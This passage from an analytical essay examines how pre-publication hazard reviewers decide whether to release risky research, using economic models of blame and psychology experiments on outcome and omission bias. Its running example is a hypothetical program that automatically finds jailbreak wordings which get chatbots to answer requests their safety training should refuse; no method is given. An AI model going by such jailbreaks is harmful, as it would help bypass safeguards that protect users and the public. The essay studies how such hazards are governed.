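# Asymmetric blame and the incentives of pre-publication hazard reviewers

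## What hazard reviewers decide and which of their errors are seen

Some research organisations run a pre-publication hazard review of their own work. One person or a committee considers what others could do with a finding. Peer review, by contrast, checks whether the finding is sound, and an ethics board protects the people who take part in the study. The hazard reviewer decides whether to release the work as written, release it with parts removed, delay it, or keep it inside the organisation.

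Biologists were already arguing about such decisions in 2001. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts how an Australian group published the finding that year that one added gene let mousepox kill vaccinated mice, and critics feared that the same change might defeat the smallpox vaccine. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines a similar debate in AI, which began in February 2019 when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and were not publishing their methods.

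These reviewers look for information hazards, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines them as risks that arise when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous, since a capable reader may work out the details alone. Even pointing to something already public can help an attacker who has many possible methods and does not know which to try. Deleting the code from a paper therefore removes data but leaves the idea, and a clumsy refusal can itself attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

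### From submission to decision

In a hypothetical case, four researchers at an AI company write a program that automatically searches for jailbreaks, wordings that get a chatbot to answer requests its safety training should make it refuse. The program works on their company's chatbot and on three competitors' chatbots. Other developers could use it to find and fix these weaknesses, but someone who wants help with a fraud or a weapon could also use it. The researchers want to publish a paper with the program attached.

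What researchers submit to a hazard reviewer depends on the organisation. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the Meselson Center, a biosecurity group at the research institute RAND, sets out one of the fuller public procedures. The lead researcher fills in a first form alongside the project proposal, usually in under half an hour, describing what hazardous information the work might produce, who might exploit it, how bad the result could be, and what benefits would be lost if the Center restricted the information. The team completes a second, longer form within eight weeks of the project's start, or by its midpoint if that comes sooner, scoring the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. The team repeats both forms at the end of the project, before publication. The averaged scores place the project in a grid, and each region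 of the grid carries a recommendation. For instance, a study with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 may go ahead, but the team should publish its results without the methodology or the sensitive data.

Who decides also varies. At the Meselson Center, leadership decides together with the lead researcher and can convene an advisory board of internal and external experts for hard cases. The AI company Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gave the role to a single named coordinator. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a committee of at least three: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert.

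In a company, managers, lawyers and communications staff may also read the draft, and they do not all look for the same problems. The lawyers can have good reason to worry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study how far AI helps people develop weapons, or who publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Communications staff consider how the press will treat the company, which is a separate concern from public harm. Conjecture's policy explicitly excluded that concern, since the coordinator was to deal with information hazards, "not PR hazards, reputational hazards, etc." Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) noted that companies rarely publish the details of their reviews, so outsiders can seldom tell where another company draws the line between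 the two.

Between full release and silence lies a wide range of choices. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, sort them by what an organisation releases, when, and to whom. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, breaks the "what" into eight grades, running from the mere idea through pseudocode, training data and trained models to a finished product that an amateur could operate. The reviewer of the jailbreak paper could therefore:

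- release everything;
- publish the finding and cut the program and the working jailbreaks;
- give the program to the three competitors under an agreement and to nobody else;
- hold the paper for six months while developers make repairs;
- withhold it altogether.

Navaie's proposal has four levels: public, public with redactions, controlled access and delayed release. A public log records every restriction, with the date of the next review and the names of those who signed. Navaie includes this record because an exception for information hazards could otherwise become "a cover for selective opacity". Silent withholding, where nobody outside learns that a paper existed, is not one of the four levels. It is also the decision that outsiders are least able to check.

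### Two errors and four outcomes

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A missed hazard is approving work that then contributes to serious harm. A wrongful block is withholding, delaying or cutting work whose release would have done more good than harm. Cutting counts because a paper can be published and still lose most of its usefulness. If a dozen developers needed the jailbreak program and no attacker would have used it, publishing the paper without the program is a wrongful block.

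Both definitions depend on what happens, or would have happened, after the decision. The reviewer has only probabilities to go on, so even a perfect judge of probabilities would sometimes make both errors, and a single missed hazard or wrongful block does not prove carelessness or timidity. Bias lies in the blocking threshold, the probability of harm above which a reviewer refuses release. Overblocking means using a lower threshold than the harms and benefits to society justify. Rubber-stamping means using a higher threshold than they justify, or approving with little scrutiny. The refusal rate, which is the share of submissions that a reviewer withholds or requires the authors to cut, is not enough to identify either fault, because an office that receives mostly harmless work should refuse very little of it.

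The table lists the possible outcomes of a reviewer's decision. It classes each paper as either harmful or harmless on balance, though real papers usually do some good and some harm.

| Outcome | Who can observe it | When | Whom they would blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful work released (missed hazard) | Victims, journalists, investigators, competitors | After the misuse, if someone traces it to the work | The authors, the reviewer who approved it, the organisation |
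| Harmless work released (correct approval) | Every reader and user | From the day of publication | Nobody; the authors get the credit |
| Harmful work withheld (correct block) | Nobody sees the harm that did not happen; the authors see only a refusal | Never, unless someone else releases the same work and harm follows | Nobody outside; the authors may resent the reviewer |
| Harmless work withheld (wrongful block) | The authors may suspect it; the people who lost the benefit do not know | Never, unless someone else releases the same work and no harm follows | The reviewer, but usually only inside the organisation |

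Suppose the reviewer approves the jailbreak paper, and eight months later the police find the program on a fraud ring's computers. The harm has victims, the paper has four named authors, and the company has a record of who approved it. A released hazard is this visible whenever someone can connect the damage to the publication.

That connection can be hard to make. Hagendorff says reviewers should consider how traceable a harm is, but concedes that a technology's bad effects rarely come down to one paper. Even when a harm is traced to a paper, the reviewer may not be identified. The Meselson Center recounts that al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical publications, and that the programme copied methods from articles in *Science*, *The Journal of Immunology* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The Center names the journals but no editor or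 referee. So reviewers are more likely to be blamed for missing a hazard than for wrongly blocking a paper, but even then blame is far from certain.

Now suppose the reviewer withholds the paper. If publication would have led to a disaster, nobody thanks the reviewer for preventing it. If the three competitors would have repaired their chatbots within a month, their users stay exposed without knowing that a repair was available. The two cases look the same to outsiders and to the reviewer. A person who blocks papers for ten years may finish with no better idea of how many of those blocks were right, and with little credit for the ones that were.

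Withheld work leaves little trace. According to Lewis and colleagues, stories circulated after the mousepox paper about researchers who had got a surprising and potentially dangerous result and thrown out their virus stocks. Only the stories remain, so nobody can now say which of those decisions were wise.

Wrongful blocks occasionally come to light. In 2013 a group reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and obtained a journal's permission to publish without the genetic sequence because no treatment existed. The decision sharply limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original group's findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make the risk itself harder to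 assess. The harm became visible because there was a published claim to test and a physical sample to send, neither of which exists for an unpublished program on a company's server.

Authors are best placed to complain about a block because they know what the reviewer stopped, and they have reason to, since a delay can let another team publish first. This puts some pressure on the reviewer to approve papers, because a block is certain to anger a colleague right away, while approval carries only a small chance of a misuse scandal later. Blocks that an organisation announces can also draw outside criticism, as OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 did. Whether the pressure to approve is stronger than the pressure to block probably differs between organisations.

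Reviewers can also avoid blame by never receiving the paper. If researchers describe a jailbreak program as routine robustness testing and post it without review, people may blame them for later misuse, or blame nobody, but not the reviewer, who approved nothing. Reviewers therefore have an incentive to keep their remit narrow, because asking to see more kinds of work means making more decisions that could go wrong, and they gain little from the hazards they catch.

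Reviewers often have a narrow remit, and often for good reasons. Conjecture's policy covered only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The Meselson Center first asks lead researchers whether a project is likely to produce information hazards. Those who answer "no" can skip the rest of the first set of questions, so that harmless projects move quickly, though leadership still has to agree. Lewis and colleagues point out that US rules on dual-use biology, research that can be used for good or harm, applied only to seven kinds of experiment on a fixed list of organisms, and that dangerous work outside those limits is easy to imagine. Authors can narrow the review further by leaving information out. Partnership on AI warned that researchers may play down serious risks if admitting them could get a paper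 rejected.

### Asymmetric blame and asymmetric harm

None of this shows that a cautious reviewer is making a mistake. Blame asymmetry is a difference in how likely people are to blame a reviewer for each of the two errors, and how severely, beyond any difference in the harm the errors do. The last part matters because the harms are often unequal too. Suppose releasing a paper does some good if nobody misuses it and 99 times as much net harm if somebody does. Refusal is then right whenever the chance of misuse exceeds 1%. If a reviewer refuses a series of papers that each carry a 2% chance, every refusal is right, even though about 98% of the papers would have proved harmless.

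Reviewers also have reason to be cautious because they can release a withheld paper later but cannot recall a published one. The biologist Kevin Esvelt made this point in a 2018 essay, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, arguing that a single well-meaning scientist is enough to release such a hazard irreversibly. Lewis and colleagues argue that doubt about the size of a hazard is usually another reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

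Conjecture built this reasoning into its procedure. Anyone could ask for a new project to start as a secret, and the coordinator needed a good reason to refuse. Making private information public required the agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. These rules were sensible if the dangers were as great as the company believed, but if the dangers were much smaller, the rules would have caused overblocking even without anyone acting out of fear of blame.

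Withholding can also do lasting harm. Each month the jailbreak program is withheld, attackers may find the same wordings while the developers do not. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether release helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether attackers could make the discovery themselves and whether a good defence exists and can spread. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can write a repair in weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe expect the security benefits of openness to be weaker in AI. Their comparison leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth and better lives, which a reviewer has to count separately.

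The harm from publishing a paper and the blame its reviewer faces can vary independently. If competent attackers already have the technique, publishing it does less harm, but a newspaper could still name the reviewer. If a hazard is severe but cannot be traced back to the paper, the harm is large and the reviewer is safe from blame. A reviewer who cared only about harm would be more lenient in the first case and stricter in the second, while one who cared only about blame would do the reverse. The relevant comparison is therefore between decisions on equally dangerous work by reviewers with different exposure to blame.

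The open question is whether that exposure shifts the threshold for blocking a paper away from where the harms and benefits alone would put it, and in which direction. Reviewers might block too much, because the public sees only the hazards they miss. They might approve too easily, because they deal directly with the authors and are hard to blame for a hazard they never examined. Or they might judge papers by how much each could embarrass the organisation, and so be too strict with harmless work that would look bad and too lenient with dangerous work that would attract no notice.

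## Models of a reviewer who fears blame

Fear of blame could push a reviewer's blocking threshold up or down. A short calculation shows when each would happen.

### The blocking threshold

Let p be the probability that a paper will cause serious harm if the organisation releases it. Let H be the size of that harm, and L the loss from blocking a paper that would have caused none. On average, release costs society pH. A block costs (1 − p)L, because blocking loses something only when the paper was harmless. Society should therefore block when pH exceeds (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

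p > L / (H + L)

With H at 99 and L at 1, this gives the 1% threshold of the earlier example. Doctors have a rule of the same form for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer. Their threshold depends on the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one. Blocking a paper corresponds to treating the patient.

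Now take a reviewer who counts an error only if other people notice it. They notice a missed hazard with probability m and a wrongful block with probability w. This reviewer expects a cost of pmH from releasing the paper and (1 − p)wL from blocking it, and so blocks when:

p > wL / (mH + wL)

Suppose a missed hazard does 100 units of harm and a wrongful block loses 5. Blocking a paper is better for society if its chance of harm is above 5/105, or 4.8%. If people notice half of all missed hazards but only 2% of wrongful blocks, a reviewer who fears blame will block above 0.1/50.1, or 0.2%. The reviewer would therefore block a paper with a 1% chance of harm, even though society would lose almost 5 units on average from blocking it and only 1 from releasing it.

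If people instead notice one missed hazard in a thousand and 90% of wrongful blocks, the threshold is 4.5/4.6, or 98%, and the reviewer rubber-stamps papers. For example, the reviewer releases a paper with an even chance of causing harm, although society would lose 50 units on average if it were released and 2.5 if it were blocked.

The distortion depends on the ratio of w to m, not on the total amount of blame. If people notice one in a hundred errors of each kind, the reviewer's threshold equals society's. Some harms are easier to trace than others, so the ratio can differ from paper to paper, and the same reviewer could block too many jailbreak programs while approving too many general ideas.

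The two biases also do different amounts of damage. With these numbers, society loses at most 5 units from a needless block and almost 100 from the release of a near-certain hazard. But low-risk papers may be far more common than high-risk ones. Blocking a thousand papers that each have a 1% chance of harm causes a net loss of 3,950 units, about as much as releasing 83 papers that each have a 50% chance.

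These results rest on several assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal:

- **The reviewer cares only about blame.** Suppose the reviewer also gives every unit of public harm, noticed or not, half the weight of a unit that brings blame. That adds 0.5 to both m and w. The overblocker's threshold rises from 0.2% to 2.5%, and the rubber-stamper's falls from 98% to 12%.
- **People blame the reviewer only for real errors.** Authors may complain about every refusal, including the right ones. A block then costs the reviewer wL whatever the value of p, and the reviewer blocks only when p exceeds wL/(mH). In the rubber-stamping example that figure is 45. No probability exceeds 1, so the reviewer never blocks anything.
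- **The size of the harm does not depend on its probability.** Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice. A reviewer who rates misuse as likelier because it would be terrible, and then multiplies by how terrible it would be, makes that mistake.
- **The only choices are release and refusal.** Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, had two thresholds, with a zone between them in which the doctor should order a test first. A hazard reviewer can similarly ask an outside expert, or cut part of the paper.

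The formula also treats m and w as fixed, as though people noticed errors by accident. In practice some people have an interest in publicising one kind of error, and reviewers know this.

### Officials who keep complainers quiet

In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007), the economist Clare Leaver builds that interest into a model of a regulator who wants to make good decisions and also wants to look competent. The other players are a company and an evaluator, who stands for the regulator's future employers or professional peers.

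The company's costs are either low or high, with equal probability, and only the company knows which. The regulator can be tough, for instance by moving to cut the company's prices, or generous, by leaving them alone. The right choice is to be tough when costs are low and generous when they are high. The company prefers generosity in both cases.

The game then runs as follows:

1. The company announces which decisions it will expose. Its best choice is to publicise mistakes when the regulator has been tough and to stay silent when the regulator has been generous.
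2. The regulator gets a private signal of the company's costs. Able regulators get accurate signals more often than weak ones. Regulators know their own ability, but nobody else does.
3. The regulator decides, and the company publicises the mistake or stays silent, as announced.
4. The evaluator revises the probability that the regulator is able.

Suppose, for illustration, that able regulators read the costs correctly 90% of the time and weak ones 60%, and that the two types are equally common. If all regulators followed their own reading, the evaluator would put the probability that a regulator is able at 50% after a generous decision, 60% after a tough decision that proved right, and 20% after a tough decision that proved wrong. An able regulator who reads the costs as low can expect an average of 56% from being tough, more than the 50% from being generous. A weak regulator with the same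 reading can expect only 44% from being tough, and so protects their reputation by being generous.

Weak regulators give up the satisfaction of a decision that was probably right when they do this, so they depart from their own reading only if reputation matters enough to them. In this example, changing the evaluator's belief from certainty that they are weak to certainty that they are able would have to be worth over 3.3 times as much to them as making a right decision.

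Weak regulators cannot always be generous, though. If they were, any tough decision would prove that its maker was able, and a weak regulator could gain by making one. Leaver finds an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour, where able regulators follow their signals and weak ones sometimes ignore a sign of low costs. With the numbers above, even a weak regulator who cared almost only about reputation would act on such a sign about 87% of the time. Weak regulators therefore lean towards generosity much less than the 98% threshold would suggest, because the evaluator knows they are tempted to be generous and allows for it.

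Which way weak regulators lean depends on which mistakes become public. If the company exposed only generous mistakes, weak regulators would be too tough. If it exposed every mistake, they could not hide their mistakes and would follow their signals. They would also follow their signals if nobody exposed any mistakes, since their reputations would not be at stake.

In hazard review, releasing a paper is the generous decision and blocking it is the tough one. The authors play the company's role. They can tell a manager that a refusal was foolish, but they have no reason to report that a reviewer let them publish something dangerous. The people the paper might hurt cannot object, because they do not know it exists. A reviewer who doubts their own judgement and wants the manager's good opinion would therefore approve too many papers.

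Hazard review differs from utility regulation in what a tough decision reveals. When a regulator moves to cut prices, the company's costs come out at a formal hearing, which shows whether the decision was right. Blocking a paper, the tough decision in hazard review, instead hides the evidence of whether the block was right. Leaver's logic therefore predicts that a reviewer who worries about the press will block too much. Much depends on whether the reviewer cares more about the opinion of colleagues or of the public.

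A sensible manager should also learn less from authors' complaints than from those of the company in Leaver's model, because the company knows its own costs, while authors do not know whether somebody will misuse their work.

### The test on American utility commissions

Leaver tested the model on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. A commission that thinks a company is charging too much can open a rate review, which is the tough decision in the model. Commissioners with short terms will be looking for another job sooner, so Leaver expected them to care more about their reputations and to open fewer reviews, especially when companies' costs were falling. The rival theory, regulatory capture, is that companies win regulators over with bribes or favours. It predicts fewer reviews from commissioners with long terms, because corrupt relationships have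 more time to develop.

The data cover 99 privately owned electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five states changed the length of their commissioners' terms during that time, and their average term fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. Pennsylvania made the largest cut, from ten years to five. The share of companies facing a new review in a given year fell from 64% to 5% in these five states and from 57% to 25% in 24 states that kept long terms throughout. The drop was 26 percentage points larger where terms had changed, with a standard error of about 15 points, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

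Leaver also looked at 11 states that shortened terms between 1976 and 1988. The share of companies under review dropped abruptly, by about 20 points, when the terms changed. In a regression that controls for other differences between companies and states, lengthening a term from five years to six raises the yearly chance of a review by 6.3 points on average. The increase is 12.4 points for the companies whose costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most, which is the pattern Leaver predicted.

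Longer terms were also associated with lower electricity bills. Leaver estimates that cutting a term by one year cost the average household about $20.50 a year. That estimate assumes a household used about 30,800 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times what an American home typically uses, so the true cost was probably much lower. The journal version, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009), reports the same links between longer terms, more reviews and lower bills.

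These results count against simple bribery, but it is less clear whether they show fear of criticism, because experience could produce the same pattern. Fremeth and Holburn (2010), in *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs*, studied 947 rate increases and 218 rate decreases between 1980 and 2000. Commissions whose members had served longer were more likely to cut rates. They argue that a commission has to support its decisions with evidence, which experienced commissioners can assemble more easily.

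Leaver anticipated this objection and replied that the number of reviews fell as soon as a state shortened its commissioners' terms, although the change would not have suddenly made them less experienced. This reply is good if the shorter terms applied to commissioners already in office. If they applied only to new appointees, the immediate fall is harder to explain on either account.

The records also do not consistently show whether the commission or the company asked for a review, so Leaver counted both kinds. If companies seeking higher prices had requested the extra reviews, however, longer terms should have coincided with higher bills. Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture*, a commentary from an American think tank, adds that complaints and favours can work together, because a large company can complain more loudly than a small one and also has more to offer a friendly regulator.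 Leaver did not compare large companies with small ones.

The test gives fair support to the idea that officials with secure posts are tougher on the people they regulate, but weaker support to the idea that fear of criticism is the reason, since Leaver measured neither the complaints nor the fear. Leaver advises giving opposing interests a voice, publicising good decisions as well as mistakes, and being wary of appointing mid-career professionals for short terms. That warning applies to a researcher who reviews colleagues' papers for a year and then goes back to working with them.

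### Errors that only the client reports

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows that ordinary supervision can produce a bias similar to the one that career worries produce in Leaver's weak officials. In Prendergast's model, officials decide whether a client receives a benefit, such as a residence permit or a medical treatment. Clients complain when they are wrongly refused, but not when they wrongly receive the benefit. The officials' supervisor investigates some cases and penalises any errors that turn up.

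Suppose an official's judgement is right 80% of the time, and the supervisor investigates every complaint and a random 20% of approvals. The official thinks a certain client should be refused. An honest refusal has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the client complains and the official is penalised. Approving the client anyway has an 80% chance of being wrong, but the supervisor checks only 20% of approvals, so the chance of a penalty is 16% and the official does better by approving.

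The supervisor could restore honesty by making the two risks equal, either by checking 25% of approvals or by investigating only 80% of complaints. Prendergast finds that the best policy combines the two, so a well-run office ignores some justified complaints and spends more time checking cases that nobody has complained about. It may also make officials take longer over each decision, because officials who are more certain of a decision have less to fear from a complaint. Slow decisions and unanswered complaints may therefore be what keeps staff willing to refuse anyone, so they do not prove that an office is overblocking.

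Prendergast's evidence comes from the Los Angeles police, whose officers draw complaints when they make arrests. *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, Chicago Booth's account of this research, reports that the department investigated between 50% and 70% of complaints in the early and middle 1990s and all of them from 1998. It fired an average of 13 officers a year for wrongdoing between 1992 and 1997, and 55 in 1998. Narcotics arrests then fell by half between 1998 and 2001. Prendergast calls the officers' new approach "drive and wave". The fall fits the prediction that officials under threat avoid whichever decision draws complaints, but these are before-and-after figures for one city that was reforming its police after a scandal, so other changes may explain part of it.

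According to Prendergast, the model applies best where the people who lose from a mistaken approval do not know about it or are too poorly organised to protest. The possible victims of a future misuse meet both conditions, whereas patients waiting for a medicine can organise. Prendergast's earlier *Consumers and Agency Problems* (2002) concludes that restricting clients' complaints can be efficient when clients and the organisation want different things. An AI company would be doing the opposite if it judged its hazard reviewers by how satisfied the authors were.

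The comparison is limited because Prendergast assumes that an investigation always uncovers the truth. A supervisor who reopens a blocked paper can examine the reviewer's reasoning, but usually cannot find out whether anybody would have misused the work.

### When openness makes decisions worse

In Leaver's model, one-sided complaints bias decisions, and an organisation can remove that bias by revealing every decision and its result. But Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that letting an employer see an expert's decisions can make those decisions worse, even when the employer also sees how they turn out.

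Prat's numerical example fits hazard review. Suppose half of all papers are hazardous and half of all reviewers are able. An able reviewer recognises every hazardous paper but does no better than a coin toss on harmless ones. A weak reviewer guesses on both kinds. Reviewers do not know which type they are, and they want their employer to think them able.

A reviewer who thinks a paper is harmless can still help their reputation, and cannot hurt it, by calling the paper hazardous. If the paper turns out to be hazardous, that verdict raises the employer's estimate of the probability that the reviewer is competent to two-thirds, whereas a verdict of harmless proves that the reviewer is weak. If the paper turns out to be harmless, the estimate stays at one-half either way. The reviewer therefore gives the same verdict on every paper instead of an honest one, and is right half the time. If the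 employer saw only whether each verdict was right, and not the verdict itself, the reviewer would follow their own judgement and be right five times in eight.

The problem arises because able reviewers are more likely than less able ones to give the verdict "hazardous". In Leaver's model, able regulators are equally good at spotting low costs and high costs, so neither decision makes a regulator look more able. Hazard reviewers may be closer to Prat's case, since finding a danger that everyone else missed is an obvious way to show expertise.

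Prat's remedy of revealing results but concealing decisions is hard to apply here, because an employer who learns of a misuse also learns that the reviewer approved the paper. The results of blocking a paper seldom appear at all. When the employer only sometimes sees the results, Prat finds that "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure". The less often results come to light, the riskier it is to reveal decisions. Navaie's public log of restrictions, which names the people who signed each one, could therefore encourage reviewers to make whichever decision looks most expert. The log would still help outsiders detect silent withholding, which Prat's model leaves out.

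Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, show that revealing results can also leave an employer worse off when one error is more serious than the other, because it can push an expert towards whichever answer will probably prove right. With H at 100 and L at 5, a paper with a 10% chance of causing harm should be blocked, since the average loss would be 10 units from release and 4.5 from blocking. Yet a reviewer who approves such papers will be right nine times out of ten. An organisation that scored its reviewers by how often they were right, without weighting errors by the losses they cause, would teach them to approve papers routinely.

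### Chains of sign-off

Organisations often respond to a frightening risk by adding another reviewer. If every reviewer must approve a paper before release, each added reviewer is another chance for a harmless paper to be refused. Suppose each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of harmless papers and the reviewers judge independently. A harmless paper's chance of getting past five of them is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so together they block about 41% of harmless papers even though no single reviewer is especially strict.

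*Human fallibility and economic organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations in which two levels must both approve a project with organisations in which either level can approve it alone. Organisations that require both approvals accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the losses avoided compare with the gains missed.

The table continues the example, with H and L still 100 and 5. It assumes that 50 papers in every 1,000 are harmful and that each reviewer mistakenly approves 30% of the harmful ones.

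| Reviewers who must all approve | Harmless papers blocked | Harmful papers released | Total loss per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 1,975 |
| 2 | 19% | 9% | 1,353 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.7% | 1,422 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.8% | 1,674 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.2% | 1,957 |

A second reviewer is well worth having. A third does slightly more harm than good, and a chain of five is hardly better than a single reviewer. A much larger H would justify a longer chain.

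The voting rule matters as much as the number of reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, point out that requiring more votes for approval leads a committee of fixed size to make fewer wrong approvals and more wrong refusals. If the same five reviewers released a paper whenever at least four approved, they would block 8% of harmless papers and release 3% of harmful ones, for a total loss of 541. Letting one reviewer be overruled removes most of the wrongful blocks. Conjecture's rule for making private information public gave every project member a veto. The loss figures leave out the reviewers' time and the delay, which also grow with committee size.

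The 41% figure depends on the reviewers deciding independently. If all five would refuse the same 10% of harmless papers, the chain blocks only 10%. Five specialists with the same training may overlap almost that much. A safety researcher, a lawyer and a press officer are likely to object to different papers, so their refusals add up.

The calculation also assumes that people review just as carefully when others share the responsibility. An approval may have five signatures and a refusal only one. Suppose people notice missed hazards and wrongful blocks equally often, so that a reviewer working alone would use society's threshold of 4.8%. If five signatories split the blame for a missed hazard equally, but anyone who refuses a paper still takes all the blame for a wrongful block, each reviewer's threshold rises to 20%. We would need experiments to find out whether people divide blame this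 way.

Reviewers may also read less closely because they expect someone else to catch the problem. Suppose each of the five catches only 20% of harmful papers instead of 70%, but still refuses 10% of harmless ones because of an alarming title or a nervous guess. The chain then releases 33% of the harmful papers, more than the 30% a single careful reviewer would release, and still blocks 41% of the harmless ones.

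## Experiments on how people assign and avoid blame

Models of a reviewer who fears blame rest on the assumptions that observers judge officials by the errors they can see and that officials change their decisions to avoid that judgement. Psychologists have tested both assumptions, mostly by giving short written scenarios (vignettes) to students or paid online participants. None of these experiments involved deciding whether to publish dangerous research. The closest one concerned the release of a medicine.

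### The same decision with a good or bad result

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated his physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician faced the same odds both times. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

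The sample of twenty students was very small, and each student saw both versions of the story. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass scenario with 692 online participants who each saw one version, and registered their predictions before collecting data. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. These averages were 1.1 standard deviations apart (d = 1.10), and psychologists usually call an effect above 0.8 large. When the patient made the decision himself, the effect was 0.77. Participants were therefore harsher about a failure when someone had decided for another person, as a hazard reviewer does.

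The replication used a single story. No group rated the decision without learning the result, so the replication cannot show whether failure lowers a decision-maker's standing or success raises it. The bias may also affect some judgements more than others. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm an earlier finding that luck changes people's judgements of how ethical a decision was.

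Baron and Hershey point out that an observer who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad outcome as evidence of a bad decision. Their experiments removed this reason for blame by telling participants the odds. Outsiders who hear about a misused paper rarely know what odds its reviewer was working with, so some of their blame could be reasonable.

In the bypass story the physician acted and everyone saw the result, much as when a reviewer approves a paper. Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to blocking one. Forty students rated people's choices between two monetary options, at least one of which was a gamble, on a scale from −30 to 30. The students also learned what the rejected option would have paid. Ratings were 9.9 points higher when the chosen gamble won than when it lost, and 5.0 points higher when a rejected gamble of the same size would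 have lost than when it would have won. So people penalise a missed benefit if they can see it, but only about half as heavily as a bad result from the chosen option. Baron and Hershey note that in medicine the result of the option not taken is usually unknown. The result of publishing a blocked paper is usually unknown too.

### Harm by action and harm by inaction

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to equal or lesser harm caused by acting. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes their best-known test of it, published in 1990. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000 would make the child safer, yet most participants would not accept a risk as high as 9 in 10,000. These participants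 would accept a risk of about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some would accept none.

The original paper, *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, also reports that participants became more reluctant when told that some children were in a group at risk from the vaccine, even though no test could identify those children and the overall risk had not changed. Hazard reviewers often know that a decisive fact exists, such as whether any attacker is waiting for the method in a paper, but cannot find it out.

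Other researchers doubt that inaction itself attracts people. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) questioned 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority chose to vaccinate when the risks of the vaccine and the disease were balanced. Participants seemed to avoid whichever result they expected to regret more, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Evidence from real decisions is thin. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) sent a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents whose answers showed omission bias were also more resistant to vaccinating their own children, but parents who already distrusted the vaccine might have given the same answers.

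The evidence is firmer on how people judge others. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020), Jamison, Yay and Feldman ran a preregistered replication with 313 online participants. In one story, a tennis player knows that the house salad dressing will make his opponent ill. He either recommends it or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Across this story and a second one, participants rated the harmful action as more immoral than the harmful silence (d between 0.45 and 0.47) and held the person more responsible for it (0.40 to 0.53). *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Some of its checks suggested that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. The effect was stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in people's own decisions,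 so it is more useful for predicting how others will treat a reviewer than what the reviewer will do.

Omission bias can favour either decision, depending on whether approving or blocking counts as the action. A reviewer who blocks a paper intervenes against a colleague who expected to publish, while one who approves it may only be letting it through. If people see it that way, they will blame the reviewer more for a needless block than for an equally harmful approval, and omission bias will favour approval. Where a paper can't be published without the reviewer's signature, approving is the action and the bias favours blocking.

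Baron and Ritov separate omission bias from status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. A paper under review is unpublished, so status quo bias favours keeping it that way whatever the procedure. The two biases can therefore conflict:

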